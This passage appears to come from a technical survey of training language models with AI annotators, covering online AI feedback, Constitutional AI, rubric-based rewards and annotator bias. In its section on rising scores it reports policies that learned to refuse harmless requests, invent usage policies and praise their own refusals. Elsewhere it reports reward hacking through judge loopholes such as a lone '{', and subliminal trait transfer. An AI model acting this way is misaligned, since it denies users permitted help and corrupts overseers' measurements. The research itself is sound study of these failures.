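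Later work suggests that reasoning can also remove useful information. Wang, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution*, compared taking only a model's most likely verdict or score with averaging over the probabilities of all the options. They tested four models on RewardBench and MT-Bench, a set of conversations with human preference labels. Averaging was more accurate in 92 of 120 cases.

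In the earlier example of order averaging, the annotator gave answer A a probability of 0.70 in one order and 0.45 in the other. Counting each result as a vote produces a tie, but averaging the probabilities favours A. OAIF and RLAIF both use the probabilities, so they already avoid this kind of tie.

The table shows accuracy on RewardBench when the models chose between two answers, with a tie counting as half a correct choice.

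| Model | Verdicts, with reasoning | Verdicts, no reasoning | Probabilities, with reasoning | Probabilities, no reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 88.4% | 89.7% | 88.6% | 90.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 68.9% | 58.9% | 74.2% | 68.6% |
| Mistral-7B | 56.3% | 53.8% | 63.9% | 59.1% |
| Prometheus-2-7B | 59.6% | 48.2% | 69.7% | 48.8% |

The three small models needed to reason before choosing, while GPT-4o did slightly better without reasoning. Wang and colleagues found that reasoning makes the final probabilities more extreme. Once a model has argued for one answer, it gives that answer nearly all the probability, so the probabilities no longer show whether the choice was close. For the small models, the benefit of reasoning outweighed this loss of information.

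When the models instead scored answers and the program averaged over the possible scores, leaving out the reasoning was better in 30 of 40 cases. With Llama-3.1-8B scoring one answer at a time, leaving it out raised accuracy on RewardBench from 72.7% to 79.3%, higher than the model ever reached by choosing between two answers. Much of the gain from averaging came from breaking ties. Llama's most likely scores were tied on 35% of pairs, and the right answer had the higher average in 69% of those.

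These results support the weighted-average scoring in direct RLAIF, which used a small annotator. They also suggest that OAIF loses little by skipping the rationale when its annotator is strong. It could lose more with a small annotator, which may be why Guo and colleagues' extra-small annotator did worse.

### When better prompts are not enough

Summaries and everyday dialogue are fairly easy to judge, and the plain prompt came within three points of the best one. Specialist judgement is harder. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, August 2026) tested whether models could predict which of two AI safety research proposals experienced researchers would prefer. The best model, Claude Fable 5, agreed with the researchers on 60% of pairs, compared with an estimated 77% for other researchers. The other models, including Claude Opus 5 and Kimi K3, scored about 41% or higher, and none was clearly better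 than guessing.

Reliable human labels were hard to get. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 135 proposals in answer to 45 research questions, and ten researchers scored them from 1 to 5. Four researchers scored each proposal independently, then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. Before discussion, a researcher's preferences matched those of the researchers in the other pair only 53% of the time. Keeping only strongly confident preferences after discussion raised this to 68%. The final benchmark also requires a gap of at least two points between the scores, which leaves 92 pairs. Filtering for confidence can evidently raise human agreement this much, so it is risky to compare an annotator's score on filtered pairs with people's agreement on unfiltered ones, as in the summarisation results.

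With 92 pairs, a model that guessed would usually score between 40% and 60%. Since Baig and colleagues tested 19 models, one score of 60% could be luck. But Fable 5 improved with more reasoning, from 48% at the lowest effort setting to 60% at the highest. It improved by the same amount when it scored proposals one at a time. No other model improved in both formats.

Several of the problems resemble those of the older annotators. Swapping the order of the two proposals changed some models' stated probabilities by up to 25 percentage points, and models that were more sensitive to order tended to be less accurate. Giving models the researchers' scoring guide helped most of them. Adding examples of researchers' preferences helped only some models. The others often relied on crude rules, such as which techniques a particular researcher liked.

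The clearest fault, caused by the prompt itself, was that many models focused on how well a proposal answered the question it was written for, despite instructions in the scoring guide not to. When Baig and colleagues removed the question from the prompt, accuracy on pairs written for the same question rose by 17 points. There were only 18 such pairs, so the size of the gain is very uncertain. Still, the result suggests that leaving out distracting material can work better than telling a model to ignore it.

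A commenter on the LessWrong post announcing *TASTE* objected that the researchers and the models both had too few resources. The commenter estimated that the researchers spent about ten minutes on each proposal, and that the models used few tokens and could not search the web. More time and better tools might raise both scores and change which proposals the researchers prefer. An OAIF annotator has even fewer resources, since it reads each pair once in each order and answers in a single token.

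Other studies of research ideas also found prompted judgements to be weak or unstable. Ai2's *Can we trust LLMs to judge whether a research idea is novel?* (October 2026) reports that small changes to the evaluation setup can produce very different verdicts. Evans (2026), in *Contemporary AI lacks the imagination to diverge or negate in science*, collected 25,139 sets of ratings from 6,749 scientists, who judged AI-generated ideas based on their own papers. Automated evaluators agreed only weakly with the scientists. Telling a model to judge as a scientist would, or letting it retrieve related material, improved agreement only marginally.

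Training on the scientists' ratings worked much better. Evans trained a 14-billion-parameter reward model that beat the strongest general models by up to 27% and was nearly as consistent as human peer reviewers. Tao and Li's tiny annotator also did well after learning from human labels, and Ye and Benton's graders became much harder to exploit after training on an expert's written critiques. Annotators trained this way need new expert data for every field, while prompted annotators do not.

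## Changing the annotator's instructions to change the trained model

Rewording the annotator's prompt without changing what it asked for changed agreement with human choices by only a few points. Asking for something different can change the trained model a great deal. To get different behaviour with RLHF, a developer has to collect new labels and train a new reward model, whereas with OAIF they can edit the annotator's prompt, and the new instructions apply from the next batch of labels.

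### Three prompts and three lengths

Guo and colleagues tested this with reply length. They trained three policies on helpful dialogue with online DPO, changing only the annotator's prompt.

Under the "helpful" prompt, the annotator judges which of two replies is more helpful and honest. The "helpful and short" prompt keeps nearly all of that text and adds that the annotator should always prefer the shorter reply if the two are of similar quality. Under the "helpful and very short" prompt, which describes a good reply as one that helps "in the shortest way", the annotator judges which reply is more helpful *and shorter*. A long reply that is clearly better should still win under the second prompt, but its length counts against it under the third.

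| Annotator's prompt | Average length (tokens) | Human quality score | Gain over SFT baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helpful | about 120 | 4.08 | 0.89 |
| Helpful and short | about 90 | 3.72 | 0.53 |
| Helpful and very short | about 40 | 3.26 | 0.07 |

Near-ties are common when both answers come from the same policy, which helps explain how a rule for near-ties shortened replies by a quarter. In *Open Rubric System*, Jia, Yang and colleagues (2026) measured how often their annotator failed to separate two answers. The rate was 6% to 21% on benchmark pairs, but on fresh samples it started at about 30% and reached 45% by step 70 of training.

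OAIF also gives a near-tie the same label as a clear win, so adding one sentence about near-ties to the annotator's instructions can reverse the overall direction of training. Suppose 40% of pairs are near-ties, and the longer reply wins 60% of the time both in near-ties and in other pairs. With an added instruction to choose the shorter reply in near-ties, the shorter reply wins all of those and 40% of the rest, or 64% of all pairs.

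The shorter replies scored lower. The "short" policy kept about 60% of the improvement over the SFT baseline, and the "very short" policy kept 8%. The very short replies beat the baseline by 0.07 points, which is too small a lead to rely on, although Guo and colleagues emphasise it. If scores vary by about one point from item to item, the standard error of the difference would be roughly 0.14 with 100 items and 0.06 with 500.

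The raters scored general quality, and 40 tokens is only two or three sentences, which leaves little room for detail, so the lower scores do not mean that the instruction failed. Someone reading on a watch might prefer the very short policy's responses. The experiment shows that the prompt can move the policy along a trade-off between length and detail, and the developer has to decide how much detail to give up for shorter responses.

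### Repairing a fault with one sentence

In early runs on helpful dialogue, the policy added a grateful reply from the user to its own answers. The annotator presumably favoured these answers because a conversation that ends with a satisfied user looks successful. Guo and colleagues also stopped this behaviour by changing the annotator's instructions.

They added a sentence to the annotator's prompt telling it to count a response as not helpful and honest if the response contains the marker that opens either speaker's turn and tries to extend the conversation. A similar sentence in the prompt for harmless dialogue told the annotator to count such a response as harmful. They left the sentence out of the helpfulness prompt for automatic evaluation.

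This fault was easy to repair. Anyone reading a few samples would notice it, and because the unwanted text always contains the same marker, a program could have cut off each answer there without involving the annotator. An instruction is more useful when no simple program can detect the fault, but then the developer and the annotator are also less likely to detect it.

### What length cannot show about honesty or fairness

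Guo and colleagues call length a simple test-bed. They suggest the same approach could extend to qualities such as helpfulness and impartiality, but they do not test this.

Length is unusually easy to control. The annotator needs only the text to judge which of two replies is shorter. The policy's samples vary in length, so there is nearly always a shorter one to reward. Researchers can also measure the outcome by counting tokens, without relying on the annotator or any other judge.

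Honesty lacks most of these advantages. To reward the more truthful of two answers, the annotator has to know which claims are true. Otherwise, it can reward only signs of honesty, such as careful wording or admitting uncertainty, and the policy can learn to produce those signs around false claims. If both answers contain the same falsehood, preferring either one does not discourage it. Guo and colleagues asked for honest replies in all three of their prompts, but their experiment did not measure whether the policies became more honest.

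Fairness is a further problem because it often concerns how a model treats different people across many conversations. Suppose a policy writes references for job applicants and describes men as "brilliant" and women as "hard-working". Each letter might look fine by itself. In the standard OAIF loop, the annotator sees only two letters for the same applicant, so even if it is instructed to prefer the fairer one, it has little evidence to judge by. It would need to compare letters for different applicants with similar records.

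A convincing test would need a measure that does not depend on the annotator. Researchers could test honesty with questions that have known answers, and fairness with matched prompts that differ only in the person described.

### Principles in the comparison prompt

Anthropic had already used written instructions for a more complex goal in *Constitutional AI*. Its earlier models often evaded sensitive questions because crowdworkers had rewarded evasiveness when labelling the training data. People can also learn little from reading tens of thousands of labels about what a model is being trained to do. Anthropic wanted to replace the harmlessness labels with a short list of principles that people could read and change.

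The method has a supervised stage and a reinforcement learning stage. In the supervised stage, a model answers a prompt designed to provoke harmful behaviour, criticises its answer against a principle, and rewrites it. Anthropic repeats this four times per prompt and fine-tunes a model on the rewritten answers. Reinforcement learning starts from this fine-tuned model.

The starting policy then writes two answers to each harmful prompt, and an annotator compares them. The comparison prompt contains the conversation, one principle, and the answers labelled (A) and (B). Anthropic wrote 16 principles and drew one at random for each comparison. Under one principle, the annotator should choose the less harmful response, the one more likely to come from "a wise, ethical, polite and friendly person". As in OAIF, the label comes from the probabilities of the two options.

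Drawing principles at random prevents any single wording from determining the policy's goal. Suppose the annotator gives answer A a probability of 0.8 under one principle and 0.4 under another. Over many similar pairs, a reward model trained on these soft labels learns something close to the average, 0.6. Anthropic found that drawing principles at random made the reward model notably more robust than using one principle throughout, but it judged this by inspection and gives no figures.

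Soft labels also worked much better than recording only the winner. When the annotator wrote out its reasoning first, its probabilities were close to 0 or 1, and policies learned to give more extreme responses. Anthropic got better behaviour by clamping these probabilities to between 40% and 60%, but OAIF cannot soften its labels in this way.

*Constitutional AI* differs from OAIF most in its timing, because the annotator finished labelling before reinforcement learning began. It labelled 182,831 pairs, all written by the starting policy. Anthropic then trained a reward model on these pairs and 135,296 human comparisons for helpfulness. Reinforcement learning followed on about 1.3 million prompts, and the annotator saw none of the answers the policy wrote during it. The principles reached the policy only through a fixed reward model, which could become stale. Anthropic suspected that using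 the same starting model for the pairs and for reinforcement learning helped, at least early in training, while the policy's answers still resembled the labelled ones.

Crowdworkers judged the resulting models more harmless, at a given level of helpfulness, than models trained on human labels. The new models were also almost never evasive. But the comparison favoured the new models, because Anthropic told the crowdworkers in this test to prefer a thoughtful reply over an evasive one if both were equally harmless. The people who had earlier labelled the other models' training data had no such instruction, and their labels probably favoured evasive replies.

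That weakens the evidence that AI labels are better in themselves, but it shows why written principles are useful. Anthropic could change a principle by editing a sentence, whereas changing what thousands of past human judgements rewarded would have required collecting new ones.

With too much training, Anthropic's models became overly harsh towards people who asked harmful questions, or added stock reassurance such as "you are valid, valued, and cared for" to most replies. Anthropic rewrote some of the annotator's principles to discourage accusatory or over-reactive answers, and behaviour seemed to improve. In OAIF, a developer could make such an edit partway through training, as soon as the stock phrases appeared.

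### A longer constitution

Anthropic now uses a much longer document, *Claude's Constitution* (2026), which covers its general-access Claude models. According to its preface, the document plays a crucial role in training and directly shapes Claude's behaviour. It mostly explains why Claude should act in certain ways, whereas the 2022 principles were one or two sentences each.

In May 2026, Anthropic reported that training on documents about the constitution, and on fictional stories about AIs behaving admirably, improved alignment in situations very unlike the training material. The model in these experiments learned from text about the principles, whereas the 2022 method used an annotator to apply the principles to pairs of answers. Anthropic has published much less about how far it still uses annotators this way, so the new constitution is not evidence for or against online AI feedback.

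The experiments raise doubt about whether the effects of narrow instructions generalize. Another intervention reduced misbehaviour on the tests it targeted but did not improve results on separate audits. Anthropic's best interventions taught the model to explain why some actions were better than others, or gave it a richer description of its overall character. Guo and colleagues measured length on the same kind of prompts they had trained on, so a policy that learned to be brief there might not be brief elsewhere. A principle about honesty or harm might carry over even less reliably.

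### Checking one criterion at a time

The annotator has to work out what a general principle means for each prompt. A *rubric* instead lists the criteria that a good answer to a particular prompt should meet, and the annotator can check them one at a time.

Shen, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *MatrixReward*, give a worked example. A user asks for a poem about a girl who doesn't give him butterflies, because butterflies leave and his feelings for her will not. The rubric has four criteria, with points for importance:

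- The answer is an original poem, with no advice, explanation or moralising (3 points).
- It clearly expresses the contrast between fleeting butterflies and lasting feelings (3 points).
- It uses imagery, rhythm or rhyme well (2 points).
- Its tone is sincere, affectionate and in the first person (2 points).

The current policy writes eight poems, which form 28 pairs. For each pair, the annotator receives one criterion at a time and answers A, B or tie. The prompt tells it to ignore everything else, including length and formatting unless the criterion concerns them. That makes 112 requests for one group of poems. The program then computes each poem's win rate on each criterion, counting a tie as half a win. These are the results for five of the eight:

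| | Is a poem | Contrast | Craft | Tone | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poem 8 | 0.82 | 0.86 | 0.93 | 0.86 | 0.95 |
| Poem 5 | 0.89 | 0.64 | 0.93 | 0.79 | 0.84 |
| Poem 6 | 0.64 | 0.86 | 0.43 | 0.71 | 0.70 |
| Poem 1 | 0.29 | 0.64 | 0.14 | 0.36 | 0.42 |
| Poem 3 | 0.29 | 0.00 | 0.29 | 0.07 | 0.07 |

To turn four win rates into one reward, the program first rescales and weights them. The weights depend partly on the importance points and partly on the poems themselves. A criterion gains weight if it separates the poems well and does not duplicate another criterion. The program then constructs two imaginary poems, one with the best result in the group on every criterion and one with the worst, and computes

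reward = distance from worst / (distance from best + distance from worst)

Poem 8 is 0.013 from the best profile and 0.232 from the worst, so its reward is 0.232 / 0.245 = 0.95. GRPO then trains the policy on these rewards.

The table makes the reward easier to inspect than a single verdict would. Poem 1, for example, expresses the contrast fairly well but has little craft. However, the four columns may be less independent than they look, since the average correlation between two criteria in this example is about 0.76. The better poems may have been better in every way, but all eight answers were poems, and their win rates on *being a poem* still ranged from 0.29 to 0.89. Some may have included unwanted explanation, which the criterion also forbids. If none did, the annotator's overall impression probably influenced its verdict on each criterion, despite the instruction to ignore everything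 else.

### Separate verdicts or one overall verdict

Shen and colleagues trained two policies, Qwen3-8B and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, with several versions of the annotator's task. A language model wrote three to five criteria for each of 2,560 prompts. The scores below are averages over four tests of conversation and writing.

| Annotator's task | Requests per group | Tokens used by annotator | Qwen3-8B | Qwen2.5-7B |
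|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compare on one criterion per request | 112 | 2.00 billion | 63.0 | 49.8 |
| Compare on all criteria in one request, with separate verdicts | 28 | 0.52 billion | 62.2 | 48.4 |
| Compare once overall, with the criteria in view | 28 | 0.58 billion | 61.8 | 48.0 |
| Give each answer one overall score | 8 | 0.07 billion | 56.1 | 39.9 |

Most of the improvement comes from having the annotator compare answers instead of scoring them. Splitting the comparison into criteria adds 1.2 points for one policy and 1.8 for the other, but the annotator uses more than three times as many tokens. Asking for all the separate verdicts in one request gives about a third of that gain or less, but uses no more tokens than asking for a single overall verdict. The token counts are for Qwen3-8B.

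This modest gain depends on how the program combines the verdicts. When Shen and colleagues replaced the distance formula with a weighted average of the win rates, Qwen3-8B's score fell to 59.8, two points below its score with the single overall verdict. When they kept the distance formula but used only the importance points as weights, the score was 60.2, also below the single verdict. So separate verdicts helped only when combined with one particular formula. Shen and colleagues compared the formulas on the same four tests that they used for the main result.

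The same Qwen model was both the annotator and the automatic judge, and no humans rated the answers, so a lead of one or two points is weak evidence that people would prefer them.

### Criteria written for each pair

A rubric written in advance can miss whatever distinguishes two particular answers. In Jia and colleagues' system, the annotator therefore writes new criteria for every pair, guided by a fixed document of general principles. It first lists the main differences between the answers, then writes weighted criteria based on those differences, and then gives each criterion a verdict *v* from −2 to 2. The program combines the verdicts:

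score = (sum of weight × *v*) / (sum of weights)

If the weights are 3, 2 and 1 and the verdicts are +1, −2 and +2, the score is (3 − 4 + 2) / 6 = 0.17, a slight preference for the first answer. Breaching a basic requirement, such as a safety rule or an explicit user instruction, counts as a difference of 100, which outweighs everything else. During training, the annotator compares each fresh answer with one other answer from the same group.

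Jia and colleagues trained a large in-house policy three times, changing only the source of the reward. The policy averaged 68.4 over five tests with a conventional reward model, 69.4 when the annotator used the same principles to score answers one at a time, and 71.3 with the full pairwise system. More than two-thirds of the full system's gain over the reward model comes from JudgeMark, a test of how well a model judges writing, where the score rose from 43.8 to 54.4. The score on a test of emotional understanding fell by a point. Jia and colleagues did not train a policy on a single overall verdict, so their results do not show whether the separate criteria were necessary.

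The system also takes a lot of compute. The annotator ran on 128 GPUs, and scoring answers took 45% of each training step, compared with 33% for generating them. Much of that compute goes into writing out differences and criteria, which OAIF does not do.

Choosing the criteria matters as much as checking them, because training doesn't reward a policy for improving on a quality that the rubric leaves out. Letting the policy choose the criteria is riskier. *Think-with-Rubrics* (Yu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) trains a policy to write its own rubric before answering, and rewards it partly for meeting that rubric. To discourage a short list of trivial criteria, it gives the largest format reward for exactly ten criteria, and none for five or fewer or for fifteen or more. This limits how many criteria the policy writes but not how easy they are, so part of the reward comes from a separate rubric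 that the policy did not write.

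## How annotator errors reach the trained model

An annotator's mistakes do more damage when they follow a pattern. *Toward robust LLM-based judges* (Zhou, Huang and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes errors from biases. Accepting 7 as the square root of 36 is an error of knowledge or reasoning, while preferring a wordy wrong answer to a short correct one may be a sign of bias, meaning that the annotator's verdicts follow a feature unrelated to quality. Online training can amplify a bias because the annotator keeps labelling new answers from the policy. Once the labels favour a feature, the policy produces it more often, and the next labels reinforce it further.

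### How a small bias grows

Suppose 10% of a policy's answers contain a stock phrase that doesn't affect their quality. When only one answer in a pair has the phrase, the annotator picks that answer 55% of the time. The idealised update described earlier multiplies each answer's probability by exp(η · win rate). Answers with the phrase have a win rate 0.05 higher than answers without it, however common the phrase becomes, so each step adds 0.05η to the log-odds of the phrase. The table uses η = 0.1 and compares this steady bias with an error of the same size whose direction changes at random from step to step.

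| Steps | Share with the phrase, steady bias | Typical range, random error |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | 10% |
| 400 | 45% | 9% to 11% |
| 1,000 | 94% | 9% to 12% |

An annotator's steady bias adds up in proportion to the number of training steps, while its random errors partly cancel, so their total grows only with the square root of the number of steps. Random errors still slow learning. If an annotator would pick the better answer 70% of the time, but one label in ten flips at random, its accuracy falls to 66%. Training then takes about a quarter longer to make the same progress.

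Unlike this idealised update, DPO limits how far the policy moves from the SFT baseline. Online DPO stops making a feature like this phrase more frequent when σ(β*h*) equals the annotator's preference of 0.55. At OAIF's β of 0.1, that happens at *h* ≈ 2, when 45% of answers contain the phrase. If the annotator favoured the phrase 60% of the time, the share would settle at 87%. Even with DPO's limit, a bias of a few percentage points can therefore make a rare feature common.

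A developer can check the labels for this kind of bias. For example, nearly every pair differs in length, so 20 steps of 128 pairs give about 2,560 labels that show how often the annotator picks the longer answer. The standard error of that estimate is one percentage point. Longer answers may really be better, so people need to label some of the same pairs for comparison. If people and the annotator disagree on a quarter of the pairs, 400 human labels are just enough to detect a five-point difference in how often they choose the longer answer. The statistical corrections described earlier could use the same human labels.

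### Which flaw a policy finds first

A policy can exploit a flaw in the annotator only if it sometimes writes the kind of answer that the annotator wrongly rewards. Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, tested whether this makes exploitation predictable. They used GRPO to train a 1.5-billion-parameter model on mathematics problems, with an annotator's verdict on whether each answer matched the known solution as the only reward. Some annotators often accept a lone "{" or the words "Thought process:" as a correct answer. Before training, the researchers measured each such pattern's *exposure*:

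exposure = answers per step × share containing the pattern × share of those that the annotator accepts

With 256 answers per step, a pattern that appears in 2% of answers and that the annotator wrongly rewards 60% of the time produces about three such errors per step.

A pattern took hold in 12 of the 36 main runs, and the first to do so in each run was always the one with the highest exposure. It was also the pattern the annotator accepted most often in only 6 of those 12 runs, so testing the annotator alone would often have identified the wrong flaw. In several runs, a pattern with a higher acceptance rate later replaced the first one. By then the first pattern filled most groups of answers, so only a pattern that the annotator accepted more often could earn an above-average reward.

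All the exploitation happened on hard problems. The policy rarely solves these, so a false reward is often the only reward in its group of eight samples, and GRPO turns it into a large advantage. On easy problems, correct answers earn rewards too, so a false reward produces a smaller advantage.

Lyu and colleagues recommend checking both the annotator and the policy before training. Their check of the policy took 4,000 samples, about 5% of the answers in one training run. In four runs, the researchers used a rule to reject one flawed pattern, and another became common each time.

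The model produced the patterns in only 19 of 174,760 answers before the researchers planted them through fine-tuning, and runs without planted patterns showed no exploitation within 300 steps. This kind of check covers only the flaws that someone has thought to list.

### Answers that grow longer

A policy's answers already vary in length, so training can pick up an annotator's preference for longer ones. Answers grew longer both in Guo and colleagues' OAIF runs and in *Self-Rewarding Language Models*. Some of the extra length may be useful, but training can lengthen answers well beyond what readers want if the annotator values length more than people do.

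Some language models prefer longer answers when they act as annotators. *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data* (Hou, Daumé and colleagues, 2026) analysed 12,249 pairs of AI-written answers to scientific questions. After accounting for differences in content and citations, it found that human researchers had no significant preference for longer answers. Gemma3-27B and Qwen3-30B strongly preferred them, while a Skywork model trained specifically to judge showed almost no preference. *Revealing Behavioral Plasticity in Large Language Models* (2026) mentions that weak annotators may also mark very long wrong answers as correct.

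The simplest remedy for length bias is to instruct the annotator, but the wording matters. When Hou and colleagues added a sentence to counter the bias, each model still gave the same verdict at least 97% of the time, but Guo and colleagues made replies much shorter by instructing the annotator to favour very short ones. An annotator can easily identify the shorter answer, but it may be unable to judge how much length influenced its verdict. Both a request for short answers and a fixed length penalty, like the one in the *Beam Model Technical Report*, can remove useful detail along with padding.

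### Training annotators to resist bias

Another remedy is to train the annotator on examples of its likely biases. Zhou and colleagues built a test for 12 kinds of bias from pairs of answers that people had already labelled. For style biases, a language model rewrote each pair, removing an appealing feature, such as length or a confident tone, from the better answer and adding it to the worse one. They then measured the share of a model's correct verdicts that became wrong. For length, this ranged from 11% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet to 74% for Auto-J-13B, a model trained to judge.

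High accuracy on unaltered pairs did not guarantee resistance to bias. Two reward models each got about 83% of these pairs right, but after the pairs were altered, one lost 11% of its correct verdicts and the other lost 23%. An agreement rate alone may not show this difference.

Zhou and colleagues then trained Qwen2.5-7B to judge, with and without examples of bias:

| Annotator | Accuracy, original pairs | Accuracy, altered pairs | Correct verdicts that became wrong |
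|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 71.8% | 61.4% | 26.9% |
| Trained without bias examples | 73.1% | 64.9% | 20.7% |
| Trained with bias examples | 72.1% | 77.4% | 10.8% |

The bias examples cut the number of overturned verdicts roughly in half compared with ordinary training. But the resulting annotator was more accurate on the altered pairs than on the originals. This is suspicious because the alterations usually attach the appealing feature to the worse answer, so an annotator can do well by marking that feature down. If it learned to do this, OAIF would amplify the reversed bias as it would the original, and the policy might become too terse or too hesitant. Zhou and colleagues did not train a policy with the new annotator, so their results can't rule this out.

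In *FairJudge*, Yang, Feng and colleagues (2026) trained an 8-billion-parameter annotator to be less affected by answer order, length and formatting. Its agreement with human labels on one test rose from 69.6% to 76.8%. A version trained without the stage aimed at bias reached 75.7%, so most of the improvement came from the rest of the training.

### Rising scores and worse answers

Besides favouring a harmless feature too much, a policy can learn to earn high scores with bad answers. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) tested for this in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*. They treated gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI, as the standard of quality, and fine-tuned smaller Qwen3 models to reproduce its scores from 0 to 9. They then trained policies with GRPO, using the smaller models as annotators, and scored the results with gpt-oss-120b.

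When the annotators scored the policy without reasoning first, their scores kept rising while gpt-oss-120b's started to fall. Giving these annotators a rubric written by gpt-oss-120b did not solve the problem.

Annotators that reasoned before scoring seemed to fix the problem, since gpt-oss-120b also gave very high scores to the policies trained with them. Tests on stored answers would not have predicted such a difference, because after fine-tuning the two kinds of annotator were much closer in their agreement with gpt-oss-120b.

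Reading the answers showed that the policies had learned to refuse the user's request, make up a usage policy that forbade it, and add their own assessment that the refusal was appropriate. The same strategy worked on GPT-4.1, the automatic judge for the creative-writing part of Arena-Hard-V2, where a policy trained from Llama-3.1-8B won about 90% of comparisons with Gemini 2.0 Flash and ranked above much stronger models. The policies learned this even though the annotators' scoring prompt already contained a rule against answers designed to win high scores.

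Guo and colleagues used Gemini Pro instead of PaLM 2-L as their automatic judge to reduce the risk of rewarding answers that exploited the annotator. In Liu and colleagues' experiment, a separate model caught the first failure, but two separate models rewarded the second. Anyone reading a few of the answers would have noticed a refusal to write a harmless story. Human audits of even a small sample are therefore useful against blatant tricks, but they are less reliable against subtle ones, such as plausible false claims that a reader would have to look up.

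The annotators in this experiment learned to imitate one model's scores, so a prompted annotator might have different weaknesses. Using comparisons instead of scores, as OAIF does, may not help much. An annotator that reasoned before comparing answers also produced a Llama-3.1-8B policy that beat several frontier models on the same benchmark.

### Whether annotators favour their own work

Researchers have often found that language models rate their own answers above those of other models. Quality may explain some of this preference, because a model that writes better answers should rate them higher. To separate quality from favouritism, Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, had models choose from fixed sentences instead of writing their own. Ten models each chose 20 story ingredients from a list of 200 sentences, 30 times. All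 ten then rated all 300 selections on a seven-point scale without being told which model had made them.

Seven of the ten models gave their own selections higher average scores, with the largest gap, 1.09 points, for Kimi K2.6. But nearly every other model also rated Kimi's selections highly. Chae and colleagues therefore controlled for selection quality and each rater's severity. An average gap of 0.18 points remained across all ten models, but it fell to 0.003 when they left out two models that gave almost everything similar scores. An analysis that kept all ten models but let the size of the effect vary between them also found no significant self-preference.

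Labels naming the author still affected scores. The researchers told each model, sometimes falsely, that a selection was either "your own selection" or the work of "another language model". The same selections scored 0.43 points higher when labeled as the model's own, regardless of who had made them. Most models raised their scores for work labeled as their own and lowered them for work labeled as another model's. In a second test, with research proposals, labeling a proposal as the model's own raised overall scores by 0.20 points on a ten-point scale but lowered feasibility scores.

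OAIF's prompts don't name an author, and both answers come from the same policy, so an annotator's general preference for its own work could not affect which one it chooses. This bias is a greater risk in evaluations that compare different models, where the prompt should leave out their names because the annotator does not need to know who wrote an answer.

An annotator's preference for answers that sound like its own writing could still affect OAIF, because the policy will gradually adopt the style the annotator favours. Chae and colleagues deliberately removed style from their main test, so their result neither confirms nor rules out this effect.

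### Hidden traits in the labels

The biases so far concern features that a person could notice in the answers. Magistrali, Berdoz and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Signals in Preference Labels*, asked whether labels can also pass on a trait that has nothing to do with the answers. Their policy, Qwen 2.5 7B, continued lists of numbers such as "796, 689, 494", writing five continuations for each list. The annotator was another copy of the same model with instructions to love a particular animal. For each continuation, the researchers calculated

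score = log P(continuation | instructions to love cats) − log P(continuation | neutral instructions)

Each preference pair consisted of the highest- and lowest-scoring continuations. One policy was trained on these pairs with DPO, and another on the same pairs with the labels reversed. The researchers then asked both policies, in many wordings, to choose a favourite animal from a list of five.

The policies were trained only on numbers, but their stated preferences for animals changed. Relative to a control, preference for cats rose by 5.47 with the normal labels and fell by 7.87 with the reversed ones, a gap of 13.34. For lions, the changes were +9.51 and −3.73, a gap of 13.24. Magistrali and colleagues don't give a unit for these figures, but their win rates are easier to interpret. On 82% of the questions, the policy with normal labels gave "cat" a higher probability than the policy with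 reversed labels did. The win rate was 96% for lions but only 52% for pandas, which indicates almost no effect.

The researchers then repeated the process, using the trained policies to write new lists. They also tested supervised fine-tuning on the preferred lists alone.

| Animal | DPO, round 1 | DPO, round 2 | Fine-tuning, round 1 | Fine-tuning, round 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cat | 13.34 | 8.24 | 1.22 | 1.92 |
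| Lion | 13.24 | 9.58 | 2.26 | 3.72 |
| Panda | 1.36 | 0.18 | 1.35 | 1.92 |

The second round strengthened the effect with fine-tuning but weakened it with DPO, although the effects on cats and lions remained much larger with DPO than with fine-tuning. Hidden traits therefore do not necessarily grow with each round the way a steady length bias can.

In *Subliminal Reinforcement Learning*, Kim and Choi (2026) looked for the same effect in GRPO. Their policies, Llama-3.2-1B and Qwen3-1.7B, wrote lists of invented words or numbers. The annotator was a copy of the starting policy given a preference for one animal, and the reward for each list was the probability the annotator assigned to it. To isolate the effect of that preference, they compared pairs of runs that differed only in the annotator's preferred animal.

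Seventeen of 48 conditions showed transfer at a threshold where about 5% of such findings should be false. Two conditions were unusable because the policy wrote too few valid lists. The effects were small, typically changing the relative probability of the two animals' names by about 7%, and the policies' sampled answers rarely changed. Removing only the part of the reward that differed between the two annotators eliminated the transfer in both conditions tested.

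The trait passed to the policy through accidental features of the lists. Annotators favoured invented words that shared letters with their animal's name, and some animals made them favour larger numbers. Whether this changed the policy depended on how well those preferences matched the policy's own internal associations. Other traits could also pass to the policy. An annotator with a stated love of harshness made Qwen describe itself as harsher, though this shifted its implied choices by at most about one percentage point.

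Both studies are limited as evidence about OAIF because their main signal was the probability that the annotator gave to the *text of the answer*, whereas an OAIF annotator reads two answers and judges which is better. Magistrali and colleagues also tried a prompted annotator, averaging its verdict over both answer orders as OAIF does. When the trait was only in the annotator's instructions, the normal-label policy came out ahead on none of the cat questions and 12% of the lion questions, so preferences moved in the wrong direction. When the annotator was fine-tuned to have the trait, the figures were 84% for lions but only 2% for cats. These results don't establish reliable transfer through ordinary verdicts, but they don't rule it out. Recording only which answer won may not prevent transfer, because Kim and Choi still found it in two conditions after replacing the scores with ranks.

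The most promising remedy is an annotator from a different model family. Kim and Choi detected no transfer in any condition when they used the other small model as the annotator, or in 16 tests with larger, 8-billion-parameter annotators. These annotators still had the trait, but it led them to favour different lists, which did not move the policy in the same way. A policy that judges its own samples lacks this protection, although a copy of the policy with neutral instructions has few traits that the policy doesn't already share. The risk is greater when the copy has been fine-tuned separately or its instructions give it a persona.
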